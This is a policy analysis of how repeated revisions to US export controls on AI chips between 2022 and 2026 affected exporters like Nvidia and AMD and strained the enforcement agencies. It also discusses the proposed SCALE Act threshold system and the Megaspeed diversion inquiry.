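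### The case for frequent revision

One argument for revising BIS's rules more often is that a late restriction is harder to correct than a mistaken one. Chips that reach China stay there and can work for years, so a later rule cannot undo the sale. If BIS restricts a chip by mistake, it can lift the restriction, and the seller loses some months of business. By this argument, the A800's 11 months and the H20's 17 months on the market were much too long. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics have faulted BIS since at least 2016 for responding slowly to workarounds.

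Even a carefully written rule would have needed some revision, because BIS could not have fully foreseen in 2022 how companies would use AI chips. BIS focused on training large models and assumed that fast links between chips were essential. Memory speed became more important as companies used more of their computing power to run finished models.

But Nvidia took only about a month to announce a compliant chip after each new limit. If BIS had updated its rules once a year, each chip would still have had about 11 months before the next update. Annual updates would have shortened the H20's time on the market by six months and made no difference to the A800's.

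With a fixed schedule, buyers would also know when to stockpile. Under the conditions China set when it approved an Nvidia acquisition in 2020, Nvidia must let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, according to the Congressional Research Service. With annual updates, a customer could use this right to buy enough chips before each revision to last until the next one, if Nvidia could supply them.

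BIS could act faster without a schedule, as Raimondo promised in 2023, by sending a letter to one company. But each quick response aimed at a single chip gives the company a new limit to design around, and less drafting time probably means more mistakes. Three of the sixteen changes in the table already corrected or explained earlier text.

A schedule works better when BIS writes the future figures into the rule. For example, the foundry rule's transistor limit for products without HBM rises in 2027 and again in 2029. Companies know about the change in advance, and BIS does not need to issue a new rule. This method suits a figure that should rise at a fairly steady rate. It would not have helped with the H20, because the rules had no relevant limit to raise.

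BIS would have handled that problem better by measuring more things at once. If the October 2023 test had included memory speed, the H20 could have needed a licence from the start. BIS used memory speed in its 2025 letter on the H20 and in its January 2026 policy, so this was clearly feasible. But each extra limit may catch products that pose little risk, and companies have to calculate and document another figure for every chip.

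### A limit that follows China's own chips

In August 2025 Moolenaar proposed a different way to update the limit. His letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), called for a "rolling technical threshold" based on the best AI chip that China can make in commercially relevant numbers. Under his proposal, the chips that American companies sold to China could be only slightly better than that one.

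Under Moolenaar's proposal, US intelligence agencies would assess China's chips every year, and BIS would set the limit using TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. A second limit would keep China's total AI computing power, from both imported and Chinese-made chips, at or below 10% of America's. Moolenaar wanted the second limit to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", which is the clustering problem of the 1990s on a national scale.

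The idea is to keep Chinese customers buying American chips instead of Chinese ones, without selling them chips much better than those they could get at home. Moolenaar objected to limits based on American technology, such as letting China buy America's fourth-best chip, because those limits rise whenever American companies improve their products. But the policy that BIS adopted in January 2026 took its figures from American chips.

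Moolenaar turned the proposal into a bill in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, lists its introduction and no co-sponsors. The bill is stricter than the letter and more exact:

| | Letter of August 2025 | Bill of April 2026 |
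|---|---|---|
| Limit for one chip | Slightly better than China's best | No more than 110% of China's best |
| Production needed for a Chinese chip to count | Commercially relevant scale | At least 25% of annual demand |
| Limit on total computing power | 10% of the US total | 5% of the US total |
| If no Chinese chip qualifies | Not stated | Officials deny applications |

The bill measures demand across all the countries and companies it treats as adversaries, including China and Russia. If the best qualifying Chinese chip had a TPP of 12,000 and memory bandwidth of 3,200 gigabytes per second, the highest permitted limits would be 13,200 and 3,520. The table is based on the assumption that a chip must stay within both limits, which the bill does not specify.

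| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No, memory too fast |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No, TPP too high |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | No, both too high |
| Invented chip | 13,000 | 3,400 | Yes |

Because this system uses more than one measure, it would restrict the H20 for the feature that made it useful. It would also allow a chip with more than five times the H20's TPP, because China could already make a similar one.

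In practice, the bill might allow nothing at first. Moolenaar's letter cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make up to 200,000 AI chips in China in 2025. Even if all of them were the same model, they would meet 25% of demand only if total demand were no more than 800,000 chips of similar power. Some may not count, because the bill accepts only chips made in China, and the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025) cites evidence that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea. If no chip qualified, officials would have to deny every application, including those for the H200, which they now consider case by case.

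The 25% test avoids the mistake of January 2002, when the government raised a limit because of products that companies had not yet made. A Chinese chip would have to be in sustained production before the American limit could rise. But officials would have to estimate both China's output and its demand, and the Chinese government could influence the result by exaggerating production to get better American chips, or by hiding it to protect Huawei from competition.

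The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) describes the system as predictable. It would be predictable in one respect, because the limit could not fall from one year to the next unless the Commerce Secretary gave Congress a written finding that a specific security threat required it. A company that designed a chip for China would have some protection against losing its market suddenly, as Nvidia did with the H20.

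The limit on all chips combined would be less predictable. Officials would presumptively deny any sale that would push adversaries' computing power above 5% of America's, so one company's approved sales could leave no room for another's. Exporters would also struggle to forecast the limit because some of the evidence about China's chips would be classified.

The bill would also make a bad measure hard to correct. The Commerce Secretary could not add, change or remove a measure until two years after the first assessment, and would then have to give Congress 90 days' notice. If the first set of measures left out something important, as the October 2023 test left out memory speed, the omission could last longer than the 17 months BIS took to act on the H20.

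## What repeated revision cost exporters

Export controls cost companies money in two ways. A company loses sales when officials will not license its chip, and it would lose them even if BIS had never changed the rule. It also bears costs when the rule changes, because its staff recheck products, its lawyers read the new text, and it may be left with stock that it built for one version and cannot sell under the next. These revision costs are harder to measure than lost sales because company accounts do not show the hours spent rereading a regulation.

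### What companies told GAO

GAO gathered a wide range of complaints for its December 2024 report. It analysed BIS's summaries of 145 public comments on the October 2022 rule and the two October 2023 rules. It also interviewed four chip companies, one outside lawyer whom companies had hired, and two industry associations. GAO looked for companies that dealt in products the rules targeted or had commented on the rules, so it probably heard less from firms that had coped easily.

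GAO sorted the complaints into ten categories. The right-hand column of this table, added for this report, separates the costs of having controls from the costs of changing them, judging by the examples GAO gave.

| Complaint | What companies described | Main source of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | The rules covered more technology than security required | The controls |
| Clarity | It was unclear which products some entries covered | Both |
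| Complexity | Two engineers could read the same provision in different ways | Both |
| Cost of compliance | Companies hired new staff and used outside lawyers more | Both |
| Industry coordination | BIS consulted too little before October 2022 and answered questions slowly | How BIS made changes |
| International coordination | Allies had different controls or none | The controls |
| Time to implement | Rules took effect before companies could study them or comment | How BIS made changes |
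| Loss of business | Companies lost sales, and some stopped exporting until they understood the rules | Both |
| Loss of competitiveness | Customers replaced American products with foreign ones | The controls |
| Supply chains | Thousands of suppliers each interpreted the rules for themselves | Both |

Half of the categories mix the two costs, which are hard to separate because GAO pooled comments on the first rule with comments on its revisions. An exporter confused by a new entry in 2022 counts the same as one confused by its replacement in 2023. GAO did not report how many comments fell into each category or estimate the cost of any category in dollars. Its interviewees did not agree on which problems mattered most.

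The complaints about clarity were often about basic questions, such as whether a particular appliance counted as a "computer". One company's wrong answer can affect others in its supply chain. A company with a factory in China struggled to make sure its suppliers understood what they could still send, and the confusion disrupted deliveries.

Some companies stopped exporting while they worked out the rules, which is the clearest example of a cost that came from the change itself. Some of the sales they held back may have been legal. GAO does not say how many companies did this or for how long, so the size of the loss is unclear. Some companies also stopped dealing with customers they thought might worry BIS, even without a specific prohibition. BIS might welcome that if the customers were risky, but companies guessing at the government's concerns will also drop some harmless ones.

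Companies also complained that interim final rules gave them no chance to point out unintended effects in a draft.

GAO also counted the rules BIS published between October 2022 and September 2024. There were three main rules, nine that BIS considered related to them, and 16 that changed its lists of restricted or unverified Chinese organisations, for a total of 28, or more than one a month. Exporters had less work than the total suggests, because four of the nine related rules only announced briefings or extended comment deadlines, and a company with good screening software can handle a few new names much faster than a new formula.

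GAO did not assess whether the rules achieved their aims, so its report cannot show whether the rules were worth their cost to exporters. Some commenters thought they were, and supported the rules as the best way to deal with military use of supercomputers.

### Provisions that companies could not apply as written

In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) sent BIS 21 pages of comments on the October 2023 chip rule. Its members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue and have an interest in looser controls. The association's points about drafting are stronger evidence than its forecasts of lost markets, because anyone can check whether two passages of a rule conflict.

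The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) commented again on 29 April, after BIS published its corrections. Comparing these comments with its earlier ones shows which problems the corrections left open.

| Provision | Problem reported in January | Position in late April |
|---|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception | BIS released the rule before exporters could file online and before agencies had agreed how to review notifications | Still asking for a formal review process |
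| Computers in 4A003.z | Four subparagraphs appeared to be missing | Not raised again |
| Headquarters test | BIS had not defined "headquartered" | Still asking |
| Temporary licence for supply-chain work | It appeared to leave out sites in countries such as Vietnam | Still asking |
| Quantity on a NAC notification | BIS had not said what period an estimate should cover | Still asking |

The headquarters test raised practical questions as well as legal ones. The association asked whether an exporter needed a certificate from every customer or could rely on a customer's website, and how often it had to check again, since a company can move its headquarters without telling its suppliers. It suggested using the country under whose laws a company was organised. That would be easy to check, but a Chinese firm could get around it by registering a parent company elsewhere. BIS therefore had a reason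 not to accept the simplest definition, but it still had to give exporters one they could use.

BIS's published answers could make things worse. On 29 December 2023, BIS told exporters that encryption products containing controlled chips had to meet the conditions of both licence exception NAC and an older exception for encryption, ENC. But under the control list, one group of these products, those in 5A002.z, was not eligible for ENC, so exporters could not ship them under NAC either. The text of ENC itself, however, listed some of the same products as eligible. The association thought BIS had meant to allow them, but a company could not safely act on that guess.

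The association also asked BIS whether an American company needs a licence to sell chip-design software to a firm in a third country when the company knows that the firm will use it to design a chip and send the design to an advanced factory in China. It wrote out two complete answers and asked BIS to choose. Under the first, the software needs a licence because the exporter knows it will contribute to a restricted use. Under the second, it needs no licence because the software itself never goes to China. Two companies with the same product could each follow a reasonable reading, and the more cautious one would lose the sale to its competitor.

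### Corrections that raised new questions

The April rule settled some of these questions and raised others. In its April comments, the association objected most strongly to BIS's new account of evasion. BIS had written that an equipment maker restructuring its supply chain to avoid a licence requirement would still need a licence, and that restructuring without one indicated an attempt to evade the rules.

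The law forbids evasion, but the association argued that BIS had previously applied the ban to deception. In 2013 the oil-services company Weatherford agreed to pay $100 million to settle a case over shipments to Iran, Syria and Cuba that it had disguised, partly by falsifying invoices. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE settled a case that included 96 counts of evasion. A manufacturer does not deceive anyone if it openly moves production so that its goods no longer fall under US rules.

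BIS did distinguish such schemes from the "established legitimate incorporation" of American parts into foreign products. That distinction protects a company that has always built its machines in the Netherlands, but gives little help to one that moves there after a new rule. BIS stated its position in revised replies to comments on an earlier rule, so a company checking only the amended regulations would have missed it. The association asked BIS to withdraw the statements and to propose any wider definition of evasion for public comment.

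The April preamble also conflicted with the binding text on masks for printing circuits. The preamble appeared to remove one type, 3B001.g, from the exceptions to an equipment control, but the binding text still listed it as an exception.

The new paragraph on indirect exports of equipment parts had three conditions, and companies could not tell whether the third applied to the first, the second or both. The association described four supply chains and asked which of them BIS meant to cover. A company that had based its checks on one reading had to review them when BIS deleted the paragraph that December.

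BIS had also added a licence requirement for the technology behind certain encryption products that contain controlled chips. The association pointed out that this technology makes the encryption work. The products reach the 3A090 limits because of separate chip technology, which BIS already controlled under another entry. By the association's reasoning, the new requirement applied to nothing, but companies still had to analyse it to find that out.

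### The write-downs of 2025

The best figures for the cost of a sudden change come from the letters of April 2025, which required licences for chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed to stay within the published limits. NVIDIA (2025) recorded a charge of $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April, for H20 chips it could not sell and orders it had placed with suppliers. AMD (2025) recorded about $800 million in the following quarter for its MI308. Each charge was about a tenth of the company's revenue for the quarter. AMD reported an operating loss of $134 million, but would have made an operating profit of roughly $670 million without the charge.

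Nvidia told investors in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call* that the H20 chip had no market outside China and that the government had given it no grace period to sell its inventory. It also said that the previous administration had approved its sales of the chip.

Nvidia's other losses belong in different categories:

| Amount | What it represents | Main source of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| $4.5 billion | Unsold stock and commitments to suppliers | The sudden change |
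| $2.5 billion | H20 sales it could not complete that quarter | Either |
| $8 billion | Sales it expected to lose in the next quarter | The control |

The last figure, from Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Data Center Revenue Surges to $39.1B Despite China Export Hit*, measures sales that Nvidia would have lost under any effective control on the H20. The $2.5 billion is harder to classify, because any control starting on 9 April would have blocked those sales, but a month's grace period would have saved them. The $2.5 billion and the $4.5 billion should not be added together, because the first is revenue that Nvidia expected from chips whose cost is probably included in the second.

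A grace period would have reduced the charge by letting Chinese customers buy the remaining chips, which the government wanted to prevent. Chinese companies had reportedly used a grace period in December 2024 to stockpile high-bandwidth memory.

Nvidia was probably better off with a late, abrupt control on the H20 than it would have been with an early one. If BIS had included memory speed in its October 2023 test, Nvidia would probably never have built the chip. It would have had no stock to write off, but it would also have had no H20 sales, which came to $4.6 billion in the early months of 2025 alone, when the chip had already been on the market for more than a year. Commerce Secretary Raimondo had also given the company some warning in a December 2023 speech.

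The loss was still harmful because other companies that saw it would reasonably hold less stock, ask customers to pay earlier or avoid designing for China at all. Some of those decisions would suit the government, but they also make the published thresholds less useful for planning.

Nvidia recovered little from the reversal that summer, later reporting only about $60 million in H20 sales under the licences that officials granted in August 2025. Demand can also disappear for other reasons. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the latest quarter. Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast. Because the US had approved those shipments, American export controls alone do not explain the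 lost sales.

### Lost customers and unmeasured hours

Research on suppliers mostly concerns the effects of having export controls rather than of revising them. In its April comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association cited a 2024 paper by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The economists followed American suppliers and their Chinese customers for three years after the United States imposed export controls. They found that the suppliers struggled to replace lost customers, and they found no evidence that production or trade had moved back to the United States or to friendly countries. Chinese companies began buying from new Chinese suppliers and bought more from non-American firms they already dealt with.

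These losses could have occurred under a rule that never changed. To isolate the effect of revision, a researcher would need to compare similar companies facing the same limits, some under stable rules and some under changing ones. BIS usually changes the rules for everyone at once, so there is no obvious comparison group.

The association said that foreign customers were avoiding American parts even when no current rule affected them, in case a future one did. In January it wrote of controls that customers "cannot fully understand", and in April it added "or predict". If customers do behave this way, frequent revision costs American companies sales that the controls were not meant to stop.

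The association gave no count of such customers, however. Its figures on Chinese factories buying Chinese equipment fit the argument, but the factories could also have simply been responding to existing restrictions or to China's own push for self-sufficiency. In 2025 the association asked the Commerce Department to study how far foreign companies had replaced American chip technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says*. The request suggests that nobody yet had a reliable figure.

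Compliance spending is also hard to measure. In its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), Nvidia warned that changes to laws, or to how governments interpret and enforce them, could lead to "materially greater compliance and other costs". The warning covers competition, tax and AI law as well as export controls, and Nvidia gave no dollar amount.

BIS's own estimates are very low. At the rate it assumed in January 2026, 28.3 hours for 100 licence applications, the 1,700 applications a year that it forecast in October 2022 would take the whole industry about 480 hours:

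28.3 ÷ 100 × 1,700 = 481 hours

Even if 17 minutes were enough to fill in each application, an estimate based on applications misses most of the work a revision creates. A company that sells 500 products and needs an hour to check each one against a new rule would spend 500 hours, more than the industry-wide figure above. If none of its products needed a licence, it would file no applications, and BIS would count none of those hours.

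### Changes that companies asked for

Some revisions saved companies work. GAO identified six ways in which BIS had responded to complaints. Three involved changing the rules again, by clarifying them, revising licensing procedures and rewriting difficult text. BIS also met with industry, published answers to common questions and asked for comments.

Some revisions helped exporters. In October 2023, BIS explained that the 2022 rule was not meant to cover telecoms equipment such as internet routers. A router maker had to read the new rule to learn this, but could then stop worrying about the old one. BIS also addressed an industry complaint with the TPP formula in the same rule. In 2024, BIS created an exception, Implemented Export Controls, for shipping certain chipmaking equipment and other items to countries with equivalent controls. Some of the people GAO interviewed said BIS had become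 better at dealing with their problems.

In April 2024, less than four weeks after the corrections took effect, the Semiconductor Industry Association was already listing points it wanted in the next "corrections and clarifications" rule. An exporter facing an unworkable provision would rather have it amended again than left alone. The number of revisions is therefore a poor measure of their cost. A badly drafted rule that BIS leaves alone for three years may cost exporters more than one it corrects after six months.

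The NAC exception, which was meant to spare exporters a licence application, could add work. Two of GAO's interviewees said that BIS had approved none of their notifications under it, so they had to apply for licences anyway.

Some of the companies GAO interviewed wanted BIS to return to issuing proposed rules. BIS could do that for a definition of "headquartered" or a new filing procedure without setting off the stockpiling it fears. It could also have had the NAC filing system ready when it released the rule, or published its answers to common questions before the rule took effect instead of six weeks after.

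When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it indicated that it would avoid long comment periods and go straight to interim final or final rules. Morrison Foerster expected this to leave companies less time to adapt. Industry also had trouble getting advice to officials. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association welcomed Raimondo's decision to re-establish an advisory subcommittee on export controls. In April it urged her department to appoint the members, and in 2025 it was still asking the department to revive the subcommittee, Export Compliance Daily reported.

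## What repeated revision cost the agencies that enforce the rules

Officials also have to learn each new version of the chip rules. BIS staff write it, answer questions about it, review licence applications under it and investigate people who break it. Other departments and customs officers work from the same text. Most of the published evidence is about a shortage of people to do this work, and only a little is about the revisions themselves.

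### A larger agency with the same licensing staff

GAO found in a June 2025 study that BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, an increase of 52% after inflation. Funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 new ones went to an office BIS set up in 2022 to deal with risky foreign technology in American supply chains, such as Chinese software in connected cars. BIS used much of its other new money to enforce the controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

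The branch that writes export rules and reviews licence applications had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The enforcement branch grew from 171 to 247. Meanwhile most kinds of work increased:

| Work | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Decisions on whether a particular deal needed a licence | 2,222 | 3,411 | +54% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
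| Checks on foreign buyers and users | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Requests to classify a product | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |

Applications per position in the licensing branch rose from 114 to 174 a year. The chip rules account for little of that increase. BIS expected about 1,700 applications a year from the October 2022 rule, less than 5% of the 2023 total, and received fewer. BIS told GAO that its workload had grown because of Russia, closer scrutiny of exports to China, and the transfer of some firearms from State Department control.

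Companies' requests for help classifying their products fell by a third, which suggests that new versions of the rules did not leave many companies unable to classify them. The evidence is weak because the figures cover every kind of product and companies can classify most products themselves.

BIS had no long-term estimate of how many people it needed. It last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of that plan in BIS's budget requests after fiscal year 2017. The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendation that BIS write a new one. In December 2025, the department told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to that recommendation or the study's three others.

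The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had already called BIS's enforcement inadequate in December 2024, after studying how American chips reached Russian weapons. Its inquiry mostly concerned ordinary chips, so it is better evidence of generally weak enforcement than of trouble with the AI chip rules.

### Money and delays since 2025

In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had given BIS, or 10.5% of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. BIS then asked for $303 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million in 2024. Torres (2026) reports that it got $235 million.

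BIS explained why it wanted the money in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025). Its field agents handled about 23 cases each, while FBI and Homeland Security agents on similar work handled 6 to 10. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators and asked for 193 more, which would have brought the load down to about 10:

150 × 23 = 3,450 cases

3,450 ÷ 343 = about 10 cases each

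BIS's whole enforcement branch had 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, 52 more than in 2024. Even if every new position had gone to an investigator, each investigator would still have had about 17 cases. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee in July that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few large settlements can produce a total like that, so it is a poor guide to how much of the caseload BIS gets through.

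Licensing also slowed. The US-China Business Council (2026), citing BIS's annual reports, reports that BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in 2023 and 62 days in 2025, when it also processed nearly 20% fewer applications. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington research organisation CSIS, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and companies with a grievance were probably more likely to reply.

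The known causes of the licensing delays have little to do with new rules. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that BIS began pausing many licence reviews around 5 February 2025, and Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes a suspension that lasted months. In its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Miller & Chevalier attributes the delays to staff turnover and a long government shutdown, among other things. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the committee's senior Democrat wrote that the Commerce Department had also lost about 20% of its staff. She cited reports that Kessler was holding up applications so that he could review the documents himself.

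The timing also suggests that revision was not the main cause. BIS averaged 38 days in fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the first chip rule. Waits grew longer in 2025, even though BIS published few rules for most of that year. In 2026 it had issued only four Federal Register updates by late July, the fewest in 24 years according to the senator's letter. But BIS was still changing policy through letters, guidance and individual licences, and its officers had to keep up with those changes too.

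### What a new version adds to the work

A revision creates work that a stable rule would not. BIS's engineers have to learn a new formula and apply it to products they have already classified. Its licensing officers and their colleagues at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State have to follow a new review policy.

A change of policy can be harder for an agency to handle than a change of threshold. When BIS began reviewing H200 exports case by case in January 2026, officials had to start judging whether each buyer could be trusted.

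GAO had found problems with that kind of review. BIS kept background reports on foreign buyers on a classified website that few people at the other departments could open. Energy Department officials did not always know that a report existed. Some reviewers recommended refusing an application just to start the formal dispute process, in which everyone would see more of the information. Defense officials also said BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences without consulting them. BIS said it had removed conditions from five, because they were redundant or did not apply. These weaknesses existed before the 2026 policy, which made officials rely more on this kind of review.

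Customs officers need to know about changes as well. An officer who doesn't recognise a new code on an export filing, such as ".z" or C71, may stop a lawful shipment or clear one that needs closer inspection.

BIS staff also had to answer exporters' questions, more than 100 of which arrived within a week of the first rule. More recently, BIS has done less of this work. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, describes an agency that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training has slowed while penalties have risen. Explaining the rules less saves staff time at first, but agents will later have to investigate some of the companies that misread them.

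Partner governments change their rules on their own timetables. BIS's December 2024 rules on chipmaking equipment exempt exports from countries with similar controls. If BIS adds a machine to its list before a partner does, U.S. officials have to decide whether the partner's controls are still similar enough, and then persuade the partner to add the machine too. Until it does, a company there may be able to sell a machine that an American competitor cannot.

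BIS also needs people abroad to check where goods end up. In mid-2025 it had 12 officers in ten places overseas. Those places included only one of the five countries that BIS added to the chip controls in November 2026, Singapore. Kessler put the number of officers at 25 by July 2026 and wanted 65.

### Which rule applied on the day

Investigators judge a shipment by the rule in force when the goods moved. They still need an old version after BIS replaces it, because the government generally has five years to bring a case. In late 2026, every version of the AI chip rules was still within that period. The table shows how some of these versions treated the same chips on different dates.

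| Shipment | Date | Did it need a licence under the chip controls? |
|---|---|---|
| A800 to China, sold by Nvidia | 30 October 2023 | Yes, because of the letter of 23 October |
| A800 to China, sold by a distributor that had received no letter | 30 October 2023 | No |
| A800 to China, sold by either | 30 November 2023 | Yes |
| A100 to a Chinese company's data centre in Germany | 30 October 2023 | No |
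| A100 to a Chinese company's data centre in Germany | 30 November 2023 | Yes |
| Large order of H100s for a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | 30 April 2025 | No |
| Large order of H100s for a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | 30 June 2025 | Yes in the text, but BIS had said it would not enforce it |
| Large order of H100s for a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | 30 November 2026 | Yes |

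A correction also doesn't apply to earlier exports. An agent who now finds that a company sent a server with 3A090.b chips to China in January 2024 has to apply the rule as it read then, before BIS filled in the paragraph it had left blank.

At BIS, technical staff in the licensing branch work out whether a past deal needed a licence. Agents use their findings to get warrants and file charges, and the staff may have to testify. In 2025, 33 people did this work for about 150 investigators. If they handled all the decisions of this kind that BIS counted in 2023, each made about 100 a year. Revision probably adds more work for them than for anyone else in the government, because they have to know the old versions of the rules as well as the current one.

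Confusing text also helps defendants in criminal cases. To convict someone under the export control law, prosecutors must prove a wilful violation, meaning that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. A seller who relied on a wrong table or an ambiguous press release can argue that they did not know. BIS can still impose civil penalties in such cases, because these do not require proof of wilfulness.

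It is easier to tell which rule applied in cases of outright smuggling. In August 2025 federal prosecutors in California charged two people with illegally exporting AI chips to China between October 2022 and July 2025. That period begins in the month of the first chip rule and ends after BIS had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. An H100 needed a licence for China under every version of the rules from 21 October 2022 onwards, so the exact date of export hardly matters for that chip. It would matter for an RTX 4090, which 3A090 did not cover until 17 November 2023. Smugglers mostly want the best chips, which BIS has controlled throughout.

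The date when some computing rentals became illegal is harder to establish, because BIS's statements about earlier rentals in its November 2026 rule are open to challenge, as Morrison Foerster warned. Some operators broke the law before November 2026 if BIS's view prevails, but otherwise the same service was lawful until the new rule took effect.

Investigators can't tell from shipping records alone whether a data centre operator broke the rule, because it also covers later changes in how the centre uses its chips. They would have to use contracts and usage logs to find out when the operator began serving Chinese customers above the limit. Because existing operators have 90 days to get a licence, one unbroken rental contract could span three periods, each raising a different legal question.

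### The Megaspeed inquiry

Investigators have worked through several of these changes in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Department of Justice (2026) published an official chronology with the Commerce Department on 17 November:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed |
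| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive |
| After the inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

No charges or court filings in the Megaspeed inquiry were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

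How the case moved between the departments is disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays a New York Times report based on unnamed officials. According to the tracker's more detailed summary of that report, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had given permission. The investigators declined a meeting, and Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. A Commerce spokesperson said the department had acted "strictly by the book".

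EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats asked Commerce for records by 1 December. The two departments' statement did not accuse Nvidia or any Commerce official of wrongdoing. The tracker also records a complaint from Singapore's government that it asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received little.

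During the inquiry BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, confirmed that the headquarters test still applied, and began requiring licences for Singapore. Investigators can't apply the new licence requirement to a sale made in 2024. To act against such a sale, they would probably have to show who controlled the buyer and what the seller knew, or that the chips were really going to China. The rule changes must have complicated the work, but no published account attributes the delay to them. The case is better evidence of coordination problems, inside Washington and with Singapore, than of harm from revising the rules.

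### Buying before the deadline

Each time the rules are revised, Chinese companies can stock up on chips before the change takes effect if they expect it. In August 2023, two months before BIS restricted the A800, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery that year. They had also ordered $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2024, which would be about 400,000 more chips at the same price.

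These companies placed the orders partly because they feared new controls, but they were also building language models and would have wanted many of the chips anyway. The plan probably failed in part, because from 23 October 2023 Nvidia needed a licence to deliver any more A800s.

The same thing happened with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In August 2024, four months before the control came, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been buying extra HBM from Samsung since early that year because they expected US controls. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. That share includes ordinary demand, so it is only an upper limit on the stockpiling.

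Stockpiles also make smuggling harder to prove. An A800 in a Chinese data centre isn't evidence of a crime, since it may have arrived legally before the rule changed. Investigators need its serial number and a delivery record. BIS can shorten the rush by applying a control to one company immediately, as it did with Nvidia in October 2023. That is also why the first two rows of the table of shipments differ.

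Buyers would stock up before a first control too, so only the stockpiling before later controls can be said to result from revising the rules. Nobody has published figures that separate that stockpiling from normal purchases.

### Would slower revision have helped?

Slower revision would have left officials with gaps they could not police, though it would have spared them some rereading. Until November 2026, an agent who learned that a Chinese company was renting thousands of H100s in Malaysia often had no violation to pursue, no matter how long the agent had studied the rule.

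Some revisions also move work from the government to companies. Since January 2025, foundries have had to check unfamiliar chip designers and report on them every quarter. BIS has to read those reports, but it gets information its agents would otherwise have had to gather on their own.

The evidence for a staff shortage is much stronger than the evidence for a burden from revision. There are published figures for caseloads, vacancies and waiting times, but not for the staff time each new version of the rules takes, because, as GAO pointed out, BIS counts the tasks its staff complete without recording how long they take. BIS could measure this by logging the hours its engineers spend on each decision about a past shipment and the version of the rule they had to apply. If decisions under short-lived or corrected versions took much longer, the extra time would be a burden of revision that more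 stable rules could avoid.

The two problems also make each other worse, and the latest budget request may do little about that. BIS is requesting $450 million for fiscal year 2027, including money for 290 new special agents, according to Mondaq, which criticizes the agency for having no matching plan for licensing, outreach and guidance. Kessler did ask for 38 more positions in the licensing branch, for engineers and other experts who would support enforcement. Added to the 2025 staff, the two requests would give BIS about 440 investigators and 71 technical experts. Each expert would then support about six investigators instead of five, and would have more old versions of the rules to track.
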